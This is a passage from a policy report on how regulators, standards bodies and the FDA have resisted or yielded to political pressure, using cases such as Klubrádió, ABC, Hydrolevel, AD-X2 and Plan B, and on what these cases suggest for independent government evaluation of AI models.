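Hungary's supreme court upheld the refusal in September 2021, ruling that the council had no discretion once the law's conditions were met. The constitutional court rejected the station's complaint the following February. The European Commission took the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Hungary on 26 February 2026. The court's *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026) explains that the automatic bar was disproportionate because it applied even to minor, formal infringements that a station had already corrected. It also lists breaches of transparency, good administration and freedom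 of expression.

The court's summary contains no finding about motive. Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) argues that the grounds were so trivial that the council must have wanted to silence the station. That inference is reasonable, particularly because the council added an unannounced financial test when Klubrádió bid again. But the court did not need it, since a penalty can be out of proportion to an offense whatever the official's motive.

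Davis's advice to confine discretion needs qualifying here, because the automatic rule removed the council's choice of penalty, but somebody still chose which stations to inspect and which omissions to record. The rule also helped the council defend its decisions in the Hungarian courts, because judges could not find that it had abused its discretion over the penalty when it had none.

### When each safeguard held

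Section 326 works best against an open order to change a program, which officials seldom need to give. In the 1960s, stations gave up airtime to avoid the cost of complaints. In 2025, ABC took Kimmel off the air even though the FCC had issued no order that ABC could have challenged as censorship. Carr also describes the agency's demands as enforcement of the public interest, so he does not concede that section 326 applies. ABC won its injunction on a claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

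Party balance at the FCC has produced dissent more reliably than it has restrained the agency. The law provides for five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. In late 2026 there were only three, two Republicans and Gomez, and the president can shape the majority further by appointing commissioners and trying to remove them. Gomez has publicly criticized the treatment of ABC since it began, which gave broadcasters an informed ally inside the agency. But Gomez had no chance to vote on the order to ABC, because the Media Bureau issued it. Staff also dismissed the petition against the distortion policy without a vote. Al Sikes, a former Republican chairman, supports the challengers in the Fox case, and Creston Valley Advance's *FCC Veterans File Amicus Supporting Media and Democracy Project* reports Sikes's complaint that the commission is avoiding judicial review by refusing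 to act.

Hungary's Media Council was formally independent too. Its members were chosen through a parliamentary process, but critics told Courthouse News that the council was filled with Orbán loyalists. A parliament can appoint a one-sided body if one party has enough seats to control the process.

Fixed license terms protected American stations for about 30 years. In 1996 Congress extended the terms to eight years and stopped rival groups from competing for a license at renewal, so nobody can now repeat the challenges to the Post in the same form. The early-renewal rule left a gap, because it lets the FCC review licenses before they expire. According to ABC's complaint (2026), the eight licenses expire between December 2028 and August 2031, and the FCC's order brought the reviews forward by two and a half to five years. Seven of the eight expire after Trump's term ends in January 2029.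 Mergers are another gap, as Paramount discovered, because a company that wants to sell its stations needs the FCC's approval no matter when its licenses expire.

Published reasons helped GB News because Ofcom had committed itself to a particular reading of a rule. They also helped Klubrádió, though much later, by showing how minor its offenses were. Published reasons are less useful when an official gives a respectable reason for the formal order but discusses other grievances in interviews. AliKhan could compare the FCC's reasons with Carr's and Trump's statements only because both men had made so many in public.

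Courts eventually ruled for the broadcaster in all three of the recent cases that reached judgment, but they took very different amounts of time:

| Broadcaster | Regulator's decision | Ruling for the broadcaster | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | April 2026 | November 2026 (temporary) | On the air, with some programs changed |
| GB News | March 2024 | February 2025 | On the air |
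| Klubrádió | September 2020 | February 2026 | Lost its frequency in 2021 |

The European judgment does not automatically return Klubrádió's frequency. The station can ask Hungarian courts to rehear its case and can seek damages, according to Sorbán. AliKhan's ruling came sooner partly because the judge rejected the FCC's argument that ABC had to wait for a final decision on its licenses. If the appeals court accepts that argument, the FCC could keep a review open for years, and ABC would have to choose its programs without knowing the result.

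### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that needs the government's goodwill is like a station with a license to renew. Opening a review can be enough to change the developer's behavior, so a safeguard that applies only to the final decision comes too late. An evaluation body could limit this pressure by setting in advance when it will retest a model and what new evidence justifies an earlier test. Someone above the staff level would also have to approve any early test, or the exception could become as easy to use as the FCC's early-renewal rule.

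The ABC case also suggests that officials should not be able to widen a review once it has begun. For example, an agency might reopen its approval of a model because of a real jailbreak that produces malware, then ask why the model criticized the president. The developer needs a rule that limits the review to the jailbreak.

Klubrádió's experience suggests that automatic penalties can be misused. Suppose an AI law withdrew a model's approval after two late incident reports. The rule would be clear and politically neutral, but an official could still enforce it only against a company they disliked. Basing the penalty on the danger caused by the delay would give the official more discretion, but a court could then review the official's assessment of that danger.

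The analogy between broadcast regulators and AI evaluators is weaker for rules about content. Equal time and due impartiality rules openly govern what broadcasters say, and American courts accepted some such rules because frequencies are scarce. AI models do not use up a similarly scarce public resource, and most safety tests are not supposed to judge opinions. An evaluator who marks a model down for its politics is therefore easier to accuse of exceeding their mandate than a broadcast regulator who criticizes a news program. The exceptions are bodies whose rules cover political content, such as China's regulator and, for federal purchases, GSA.

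But a political motive may be harder to detect in an AI test than in a broadcast ruling. Anyone can watch the program a regulator objected to and judge the complaint, but few outsiders can repeat a test of an AI model's hacking ability.

Delay can also do more harm with AI models than with broadcasts. ABC's stations can stay on the air until their last appeal is decided because airing Jimmy Kimmel's show for a few more months endangers nobody. The same rule would have kept Anthropic's models available in June 2026 while a court examined the government's reasons, but it would have done so even if foreign intelligence services had been using the models to break into hospitals.

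## How do standards bodies keep technical judgments from being steered?

Standards bodies resemble AI evaluators more closely than broadcast regulators do. They judge whether products are safe or work as claimed, few outsiders can repeat their tests, and many of their experts work for companies with a stake in the results. In two American cases, people tied to established manufacturers steered a private standards body against a rival. In a third, politicians forced out the head of a government laboratory whose test results had been unfavorable to a small business.

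### How a voluntary standard closes a market

A technical standard is a written set of requirements for a product, material or procedure. Private organizations write many American standards. Typically someone proposes a text, a committee of volunteer experts revises it, the public comments, and the committee or the wider membership votes. After publication, users write to ask what a clause means. The committee's answers, called interpretations, matter most when a new product does something the drafters did not foresee.

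A voluntary standard has no legal force until a government writes it into law, but buyers often treat it as binding. The Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes the influence of one such standard, the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code with little or no change. Certification laboratories normally won't list a product that doesn't meet it, many insurers won't cover buildings that depart from it, and many contractors won't use products that fall outside it. A manufacturer can therefore lose its customers even where its product is legal.

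### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge, because a boiler that runs low on water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut off the fuel by mistake. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, a McDonnell & Miller customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

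The Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes McDonnell & Miller's response. John James, one of the company's vice presidents, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the chairman, so Hardin wrote the reply. He treated it as "unofficial", which meant he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it on the society's stationery without checking it.

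The reply warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. It left out an obvious solution, mounting the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint in May 1972. In June the parent committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and Hydrolevel still had trouble selling the device. ASME investigated after the Wall Street Journal wrote about the dispute in 1974. It cleared all its officials without discovering that James had been involved in the original inquiry. His involvement became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee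 in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though Hardin and James had not acted for ASME's benefit. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses, and that making it liable only for conduct it had approved would encourage it not to look for them. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. By the time of the ruling, ASME had begun publishing all its written interpretations of its codes. The review before publication turned up a few that needed technical correction.

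### Allied Tube and the electrical code

Hardin and James kept their decision away from the full committee. In the second case, steel companies won a vote of the whole membership by bringing in new members.

The National Fire Protection Association revises the National Electrical Code every three years. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to allow its product too. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed votes from a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

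Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them, so it rejected Indian Head's appeal.

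Indian Head sued and won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. The jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process, even though it had followed the rules and had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's claim that it was immune because it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. The majority held that an association cannot legitimize its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting rules too weak to prevent it.

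Both cases involved commercial rivalry, and neither body belonged to a government. But a politician who wanted to hurt a company could use the same methods, having an ally answer an inquiry or packing a committee before a vote.

### The Bureau of Standards and AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, belonged to the Commerce Department, as the government's AI testing center does now. It tested products for other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, but could not ban anything. Since 1919 it had tested additives that were supposed to improve or revive car batteries, and had never found one that worked.

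Jess Ritchie, a self-educated engineer, sold a battery additive called AD-X2 and insisted that it was different from other additives. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that it consisted mainly of two common salts and did nothing useful. But Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and he asked his distributors to write to their senators. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

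Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, hoped to end the dispute with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the Bureau put AD-X2 in half of the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's representatives could not tell the plates of treated batteries from those of untreated ones. Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had changed a limit on the strength of the battery acid. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to the change, but they had put nothing in writing.

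In December 1952 the Senate's small business committee publicized tests done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), along with a statement by Ritchie's scientific consultant that the tests proved AD-X2 was valuable. MIT had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value in its report. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, that treated batteries produced smaller bubbles while charging in very weak acid.

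#### The dismissal

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and his Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had promised a better climate for business. In late February the Post Office ordered Ritchie's mail stopped as fraudulent, then suspended the order three days later, partly at Weeks's request. On 4 March an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, barred the National Bureau of Standards from giving the public any information about battery additives. The department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn its circular on the subject, but settled for having the copies locked away. The cover of the Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, reserves public release to the Commerce Department.

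On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". Physics Today reported that Weeks and his associates had told the press Astin would have had to go even without the dispute over the additive AD-X2, although Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about AD-X2.

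Weeks was reasonably concerned that the Bureau's findings could lead other agencies to stop a small company's advertising or its mail, which few small companies could afford to fight. The Bureau had also broken its own policy against condemning brands in public. It had asked a private business group, the National Better Business Bureau, whether to issue a new statement about additives, and later let the group publish the finding against AD-X2 by name. These were good reasons to reform the Bureau's procedures, but they did not make customers' testimonials more reliable than a controlled test.

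#### The scientists' response

History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that on 3 April employees arriving for work found a bouquet of carnations at the gates "in memory of" Astin. As many as 400 of them threatened to quit. The Bureau also did weapons research, and the official in charge of that research warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile program.

Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in his post for the time being. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. He reinstated Astin permanently in August, on the unanimous advice of the Bureau's outside advisory committee, and Sheaffer resigned the next month.

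The Academy's committee reported at the end of October. It called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and found AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The report did not decide what happened to Astin or Ritchie. Bronk had already protected Astin's job by bargaining over whether the review would happen at all. The Post Office had canceled its fraud order against Ritchie in August, and the FTC dismissed its complaint against him in 1956.

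Another committee recommended dividing responsibility for commercial product tests between the secretary and the director, to keep the Bureau out of politics. The Bureau eventually stopped doing such tests, according to NIST. That removed the cause of the trouble, but federal agencies and the public lost a source of impartial information.

### The safeguards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit that accredits organizations to write national standards. Its *Essential Requirements* set minimum rules for them:

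- **Openness:** anyone whom a standard directly and materially affects may take part, and fees must not be a barrier.
- **Balance:** the voting committee should include a range of interests. For safety standards, the traditional limit is that no interest group, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats.
- **Consensus:** the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. Approval normally takes a majority of the committee's members and two-thirds of the votes cast.
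- **Appeals:** a person who objects to how the committee acted can appeal to an impartial panel, and then to ANSI.

Testing laboratories follow different rules, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to impartiality, including those from its owners and its employees' relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It must also keep records complete enough for someone to repeat a test, and have complaints decided or reviewed by people who did not do the original work. Accreditation bodies inspect laboratories against these rules.

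The table shows where a safeguard could have interrupted each abuse. Some of the remedies go beyond the ANSI and ISO/IEC rules.

| Case | Step | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrolevel | Hardin answers a question he helped write | Exclude interested people and require a second reviewer |
| Hydrolevel | Customers see the answer before Hydrolevel does | Publish interpretations and notify affected companies |
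| Allied Tube | Recruits outvote the other members | Give the final vote to a balanced committee |
| Allied Tube | The board rejects the appeal | Let an appeal succeed if one interest dominated the process |
| AD-X2 | Ritchie disputes the test conditions | Have both sides sign the method before the test |
| AD-X2 | Weeks demands Astin's resignation | Limit by law the grounds for removing the director |

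ANSI's voting rules would not have covered Hardin's letter, because ANSI leaves interpretations to each organization's own written policy. Even a subcommittee vote might not have helped Hydrolevel, since the subcommittee upheld part of the letter when it considered the complaint with James as chair. Committee review needs a rule that keeps interested members out of the decision.

The two-thirds rule can also make it easier to block a rival, because opponents need only slightly more than a third of the votes to defeat a proposal. An interest group that held a full third of the seats could do so with one or two allies. If all 230 steel recruits voted, they were only 29 percent of the voters, below the one-third limit. Without them the proposal would have passed by 390 votes to 164, or 70 percent. ANSI's rules are therefore better at stopping a faction from forcing a standard through than at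 stopping it from keeping a new product out.

ISO/IEC 17025 would have helped the Bureau answer Ritchie's complaints, but it would not have protected Astin from Weeks, because it binds only a laboratory and its managers. An accreditation body could have withdrawn the Bureau's accreditation after a political dismissal, which would have embarrassed Weeks but also punished the scientists.

### Slowness and industry dominance

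These procedures take time, and a company can run out of money while it waits. Hydrolevel waited more than 13 months after Hardin's letter for ASME to say that the code allowed time delays. The electrical code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three stories in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987, seven years after the expert panel had approved it.

Defenders of the system reply that a body can issue an interim standard while the full process continues. This helps only if the rules define urgency in advance and someone neutral applies the definition. When Indian Head asked the fire protection association for an interim standard, the association refused because it did not consider the matter urgent enough. An interim standard should also expire on a fixed date, or whoever benefits from it will have a reason to delay the permanent one.

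Industry dominance is harder to prevent. Manufacturers can pay employees to spend weeks on a committee, while consumers and small companies usually cannot. Some companies also seek influence deliberately. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive attributed part of the company's success to James's skill in getting code-writing bodies to favor its products, which the executive described as a planned strategy.

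Balanced membership reduces the problem only if the categories reflect people's real interests. Hardin worked for an insurance company, so a committee that counted seats by industry would have counted him as an insurer, not a manufacturer. But the conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in his employer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. A committee needs to know who owns its members' employers and what else its members stand to gain, and to update that information when companies change hands.

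### How far this fits AI

Some of these safeguards would work for AI with little change. An evaluation body could agree on its test conditions with the developer in writing, as Astin and Ritchie failed to do, and could hide models' names from the people who grade the answers. It could also publish its interpretations of standards. Suppose a standard requires filters to screen a model's answers "before delivery", and a developer's employee asks whether a filter that checks each sentence as it appears would qualify. If the body unofficially answered "no", a rival that uses such a filter could lose government contracts before it learned that anyone had asked.

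An AI evaluation body would struggle to find disinterested people to make its decisions. Many of the people who know how to draw out an advanced model's abilities work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to, and private evaluators depend on developers for access. A committee that excluded all of them might not understand the tests. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said that the steel companies remained free to present evidence to a neutral body but not to pack it with voters who shared their interests. Similarly, a developer's engineers could explain a jailbreak to an evaluation panel and criticize the panel's methods, but leave before it decides whether a model passes.

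Officials could also misuse the conflict-of-interest rules. The reported removal of Collin Burns from CAISI shows how a past job at a disfavored company can be given as the reason for dismissing someone, whether or not it is the real reason. Officials would have less room to do this if the rules barred former employees of any developer from judging its models or its competitors' for a fixed period, rather than leaving each case to be decided separately. The period would have to be short, because a long one would exclude most candidates.

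A three-year revision cycle would be too slow for models that developers replace within months. Standards bodies could instead set long-term rules for matters that change slowly, such as who may vote, what evaluators must record and how a developer appeals. They could let evaluators update the test questions under interim rules that expire.

Laboratory accreditation would help less at first, because it depends on methods that scientists have already validated. Battery capacity has an agreed definition, whereas an AI model's score can depend on which prompt the testers use, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. An accredited laboratory could run a poor test impartially and get the same misleading result every time. It also could not decide what score counts as dangerous if a government agency sets the threshold.

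AI evaluators could not count on the support that saved Astin's job in 1953. The Bureau scientists' threat to resign worked partly because the government needed those who worked on weapons. AI evaluators could make a credible threat too, since they could easily find jobs with developers, but an administration that wanted fewer unwelcome findings might be glad to see them go.

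## How do drug agencies protect product decisions from politics, and when has that failed?

The National Bureau of Standards eventually stopped testing commercial products, which got it out of political fights over them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot stop reviewing drugs, because no company may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. It has therefore built up many steps between a company's data and the final decision. Officials of both parties have interfered with those steps, and in the best-documented case a court was able to reconstruct how the officials interfered.

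### From application to signed decision

American law bases approval of a new drug mainly on whether it is safe and effective, not on whether it offends voters. The company must use all reasonably applicable tests to show that the drug is safe, and adequate and well-controlled studies to show that it works.

The company and the FDA do much of their arguing about evidence before the main trials begin. They usually discuss the design of these trials, including the endpoint, which is the outcome a trial measures, such as survival or infection. They can put the design in a written agreement. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can depart from the agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue that has emerged since then.

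After a drug's trials, FDA physicians, statisticians and other specialists write separate reviews. The agency may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the drug in public and vote, but it does not have to follow the vote. A designated official then signs the decision. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes the staff reviews. A company can challenge a rejection in court, and other people can petition the agency and sue if it denies the petition.

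The FDA usually approves a drug after its advisory committee votes in favor. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that between 2010 and 2021 the agency granted approval after 97 percent of favorable votes and withheld it after 67 percent of negative ones. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) counted a wider range of recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22 percent of them. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its committee.

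An agency's departure from its advisory committee's advice is not, on its own, evidence of political misuse. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although no committee member had voted to accept its one successful large trial as primary evidence that it worked. The agency approved it because it reduced a protein in the brain, a rationale the agency had not put to the committee. Critics mostly blamed the FDA's closeness to the manufacturer, not politicians.

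### Plan B and the first refusal

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In February 2001, 66 organizations petitioned the agency to allow sales without a prescription, and the manufacturer applied for the same change in April 2003. The legal question was whether people could use the drug safely and effectively without a doctor's supervision.

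In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman describes how the commissioner's office influenced the advisory committee before it met. FDA staff normally proposed members and sent the names up for clearance, but this time the office sent names down to staff, seeking what it called a "balance of opinion". Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA drug official, testified that many of these candidates were active in the antiabortion movement and had little experience with clinical trials.

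The committee still supported the change by 23 votes to 4 on 16 December 2003. Its members agreed unanimously that the drug was safe to use without a prescription. They also voted 27 to 1 that the results of the manufacturer's main consumer study applied to the wider population of likely users.

Within weeks, two senior officials told Kweder and a colleague that the FDA could not approve the application in that round. Kweder testified that one of them said the White House was involved and that many constituents would be unhappy with over-the-counter sales. On 15 January 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug center, told reviewers that the commissioner's office had decided to refuse the application. The office said the data on adolescents were inadequate, but the reviewers were still analyzing data on that age group.

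Galson signed the refusal on 6 May 2004. He argued that younger adolescents might behave differently, and that the main study had included only 22 people aged 16 or under, compared with 518 who were older. An honest reviewer could have made this scientific argument, but the staff had answered it with other studies, which included about 1,000 people in the younger group and found no increase in risky sexual behavior. A colleague testified that Galson had said privately that he might lose his job if he did not agree to the refusal.

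### The GAO's comparison

Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) compared the refusal with 67 other decisions on switching drugs from prescription to over-the-counter sale between 1994 and 2004. It identified four unusual features:

- The directors who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign.
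- High-level managers were more involved than in other switch applications.
- Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether management had decided before the reviews were finished.
- Galson's reasoning about adolescents' cognitive maturity was new for a decision of this kind.

Advisory committees had considered 23 of the applications. Plan B was the only one that the FDA refused after the committee had recommended approval.

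The FDA objected that senior managers naturally take part in controversial decisions. GAO replied that the FDA's examples all concerned prescription drugs. The FDA also denied that Galson's reasoning was novel, although Galson had told investigators it was unprecedented for an over-the-counter application. Galson said he had been "90 percent sure" of refusing in January but had made the final decision in May.

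The investigators did not examine the FDA's contacts with other parts of the executive branch, so they could show that the decision was abnormal, but not that the White House had caused it.

### Delay and the 2009 ruling

The manufacturer applied again in July 2004, asking to sell over the counter only to people aged 16 and over. By early 2005 Galson was ready to approve sales to people aged 17 and over. The acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, took away Galson's authority to decide, and the review stopped for seven months.

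Two Democratic senators, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray, blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner until the health secretary promised a decision by 1 September. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July, but in August he postponed the decision again to ask the public whether the FDA needed a new regulation to enforce an age limit. Susan Wood, who ran the agency's women's health office, resigned in protest. The FDA received about 47,000 comments and concluded eleven months later that it did not need the regulation.

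Clinton and Murray also threatened to block the next nominee, Andrew von Eschenbach. On 31 July 2006, the day before his confirmation hearing, the FDA announced that it might soon allow sales to women aged 18 and over, and it approved them on 24 August. The senators' pressure was political too, though they demanded a decision rather than a particular answer.

The petitioners had sued in January 2005. In March 2009 Korman ruled that the FDA had not acted in good faith. He applied a test from earlier cases, which required that political pressure was intended to make the agency consider legally irrelevant factors and that it succeeded. He overturned the FDA's refusal of the petition and ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the drug, since its scientists and managers had agreed that they could use it safely. He left the question of younger girls to the FDA, partly because a new president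 had nominated new leaders for it.

### The health secretary overrules the FDA

The next intervention was public and came from a Democratic administration. By December 2011 the FDA was ready to approve Plan B One-Step, a single-pill version, for over-the-counter sale at all ages. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg wrote that the evidence supported approval. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse.

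Sebelius explained in a memo that the manufacturer's studies did not cover every age at which girls could become pregnant. About 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by age 11.1, and Sebelius argued that girls this young differ cognitively from older adolescents. President Obama defended the decision as a precaution against 10- and 11-year-olds buying medicine unsupervised. Sebelius also had a legal argument, because Congress gives the power to approve drugs to the secretary, who delegates it to the commissioner.

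In April 2013 Korman, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, rejected these reasons. The FDA had told the manufacturer that its study did not have to enroll a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius had refused the drug for lacking data that the agency had waived. In her memo, she identified no harm that the drug would do to young girls and did not explain why 14- or 15-year-olds should need a prescription. For other drugs that might be unsuitable for children, the FDA relied on warning labels.

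Korman called the motive "obviously political", noting that an election was approaching and Sebelius had not filed a statement about her reasons. The evidence of motive was weaker than in 2009, when officials had testified about White House involvement. The waived data and the inconsistent treatment of other drugs were firmer grounds, because they made the refusal unreasonable whatever Sebelius intended.

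The judge gave the FDA 30 days to allow emergency contraceptives of this type to be sold without age limits, though the agency could limit the change to the single-pill product. The government chose that narrower option in June, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. *One-Step, Step One* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that the FDA gave its approval on 20 June, more than twelve years after the petition.

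### What let the court see the departure

The FDA's ordinary procedures had left evidence of what it would normally have done. The committee's vote was on record, and reviewers had written down their conclusions before Galson signed the refusal. The missing signatures showed who disagreed. Investigators could call the refusal unusual because they compared it with the 67 other decisions, and the Plan B file alone would not have been enough.

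The legal test also mattered. John Jenkins, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, had written that the agency had authority to consider only whether adolescents could use the drug properly, and that worries about their decisions to have sex fell outside it. If the law had required the FDA to consider "the public interest", as it requires the broadcast regulator to do, managers could have argued that weighing those worries was part of their job.

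But the strongest evidence of White House involvement came from sworn testimony. Courts normally review only the file an agency compiled when it made its decision. The judges in this case allowed more evidence because the petitioners had first used the procedural oddities to make a strong showing of bad faith. In the second round, outsiders again supplied facts that the FDA had left out. Korman learned about the waived data from sworn statements the petitioners filed, and about the secretary's delegation of authority from a former FDA official.

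### The vaccine guidance of 2020

In autumn 2020, FDA officials resisted political pressure. President Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the 3 November election. The agency planned to ask companies seeking emergency authorization for a median of at least two months of safety follow-up, so at least half of a trial's participants would have to be two months or more past their last dose.

A 2022 report by the Democratic majority on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reconstructs the dispute from messages and an interview with the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn. Hahn said the agency chose the two-month period after studying when side effects tend to appear, and told manufacturers about it informally during the summer. In September the agency sent formal guidance to the White House, where officials objected to the period and asked for changes. Trump called the guidance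 "a political move" on 23 September.

The White House also objected on scientific grounds. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports that a senior official told the Associated Press there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement. There is no exact day on which a vaccine becomes safe enough, so officials could reasonably have debated a shorter period. But the World Health Organization's proposed criteria called for more safety data than the FDA's, which makes it less likely that the FDA chose two months to hurt Trump.

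Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, found another route to publication. The agency was preparing papers for an advisory committee meeting on 22 October, with an appendix summarizing what it had told manufacturers, including the two-month period. It posted the papers on 6 October. Hahn said he told the White House beforehand but did not ask for permission. The White House then approved the formal guidance, and the FDA issued it the same day, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

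A week before publication, Marks said that the companies already knew what the FDA expected and that the guidelines were meant to help the public see it.

#### Why the early criteria helped

Pfizer began its large trial on 27 July, with two doses three weeks apart. The FDA required half of the participants to be at least two months past their second dose, and even the first volunteers could not reach that point until mid-October. An official who wanted an authorization before the election would therefore have had to waive a published requirement. The FDA also set the requirement before anyone knew which vaccine would work, so it could not have used a company's results to choose a number that would help or hurt that company.

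Pfizer applied on 20 November. The advisory committee met on 10 December, and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. By then the criteria protected the agency less, because the company had met them and the only remaining dispute was over how fast the FDA was moving. The Select Subcommittee cites press reports that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine on 11 December. Hahn recalled an unfinished remark that could have referred to his job.

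Republicans disputed the committee's fairness, and their staff report, *Select Subcommittee Republicans’ Findings and Democrats’ Failures* (2022), called it a "hatchet" that Democrats used against political opponents. But reporters described the blocked guidance and the posted papers at the time, so the public sequence of events does not depend on the committee's account.

The Biden administration was also accused of political timing. In August 2021 it announced that adults could start receiving booster shots the week of 20 September, although the FDA had not finished its review. On 17 September the FDA's advisory committee voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then supported them for older and high-risk people. The FDA initially authorized boosters for narrower groups than the administration had announced. House Republicans later investigated whether the FDA had rushed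 its full approval of Pfizer's vaccine because of plans for vaccine mandates, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Wenstrup Investigates FDA’s Rushed Approval of the COVID-19 Vaccine*.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

During Trump's second term, the FDA's leaders have relied less on some of the procedures that exposed the Plan B decision.

#### Advisory committees and vaccines

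In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to stop convening committees to vote on individual drugs. He considered them redundant and a lot of work. The commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that formal committees were slow and expensive and often had conflicts of interest. He instead held discussions with experts the agency had selected. Committees are expensive, and the FDA had been using them less for years. But without a recorded vote, outsiders lose an independent judgment to compare with the agency's decision.

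Makary and Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks as head of the vaccine center, also announced a major vaccine policy in a medical journal. Their May 2025 article said the FDA would generally require new randomized trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. They argued that the benefit of repeated boosters for this group was uncertain and that many other wealthy countries already limited boosters to people at higher risk. Those are scientific reasons, but they published the article two days before the vaccine committee met and did not ask for the committee's advice on the policy. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who followed Makary, has since retreated from policies issued this way, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

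The FDA's dispute with Moderna in February 2026 showed the value of agreeing on a trial's design beforehand. The agency refused to review the company's flu vaccine, saying the trial had compared it with a standard-dose vaccine instead of the stronger one recommended for older people. Moderna produced earlier correspondence in which the FDA had called the standard dose acceptable. The government replied that the FDA had also recommended the stronger vaccine for older participants and Moderna had ignored the advice. About a week after the refusal became public, the agency agreed to review a revised application. The correspondence let outsiders check both accounts, but it did not reveal why the FDA had refused.

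#### Mifepristone

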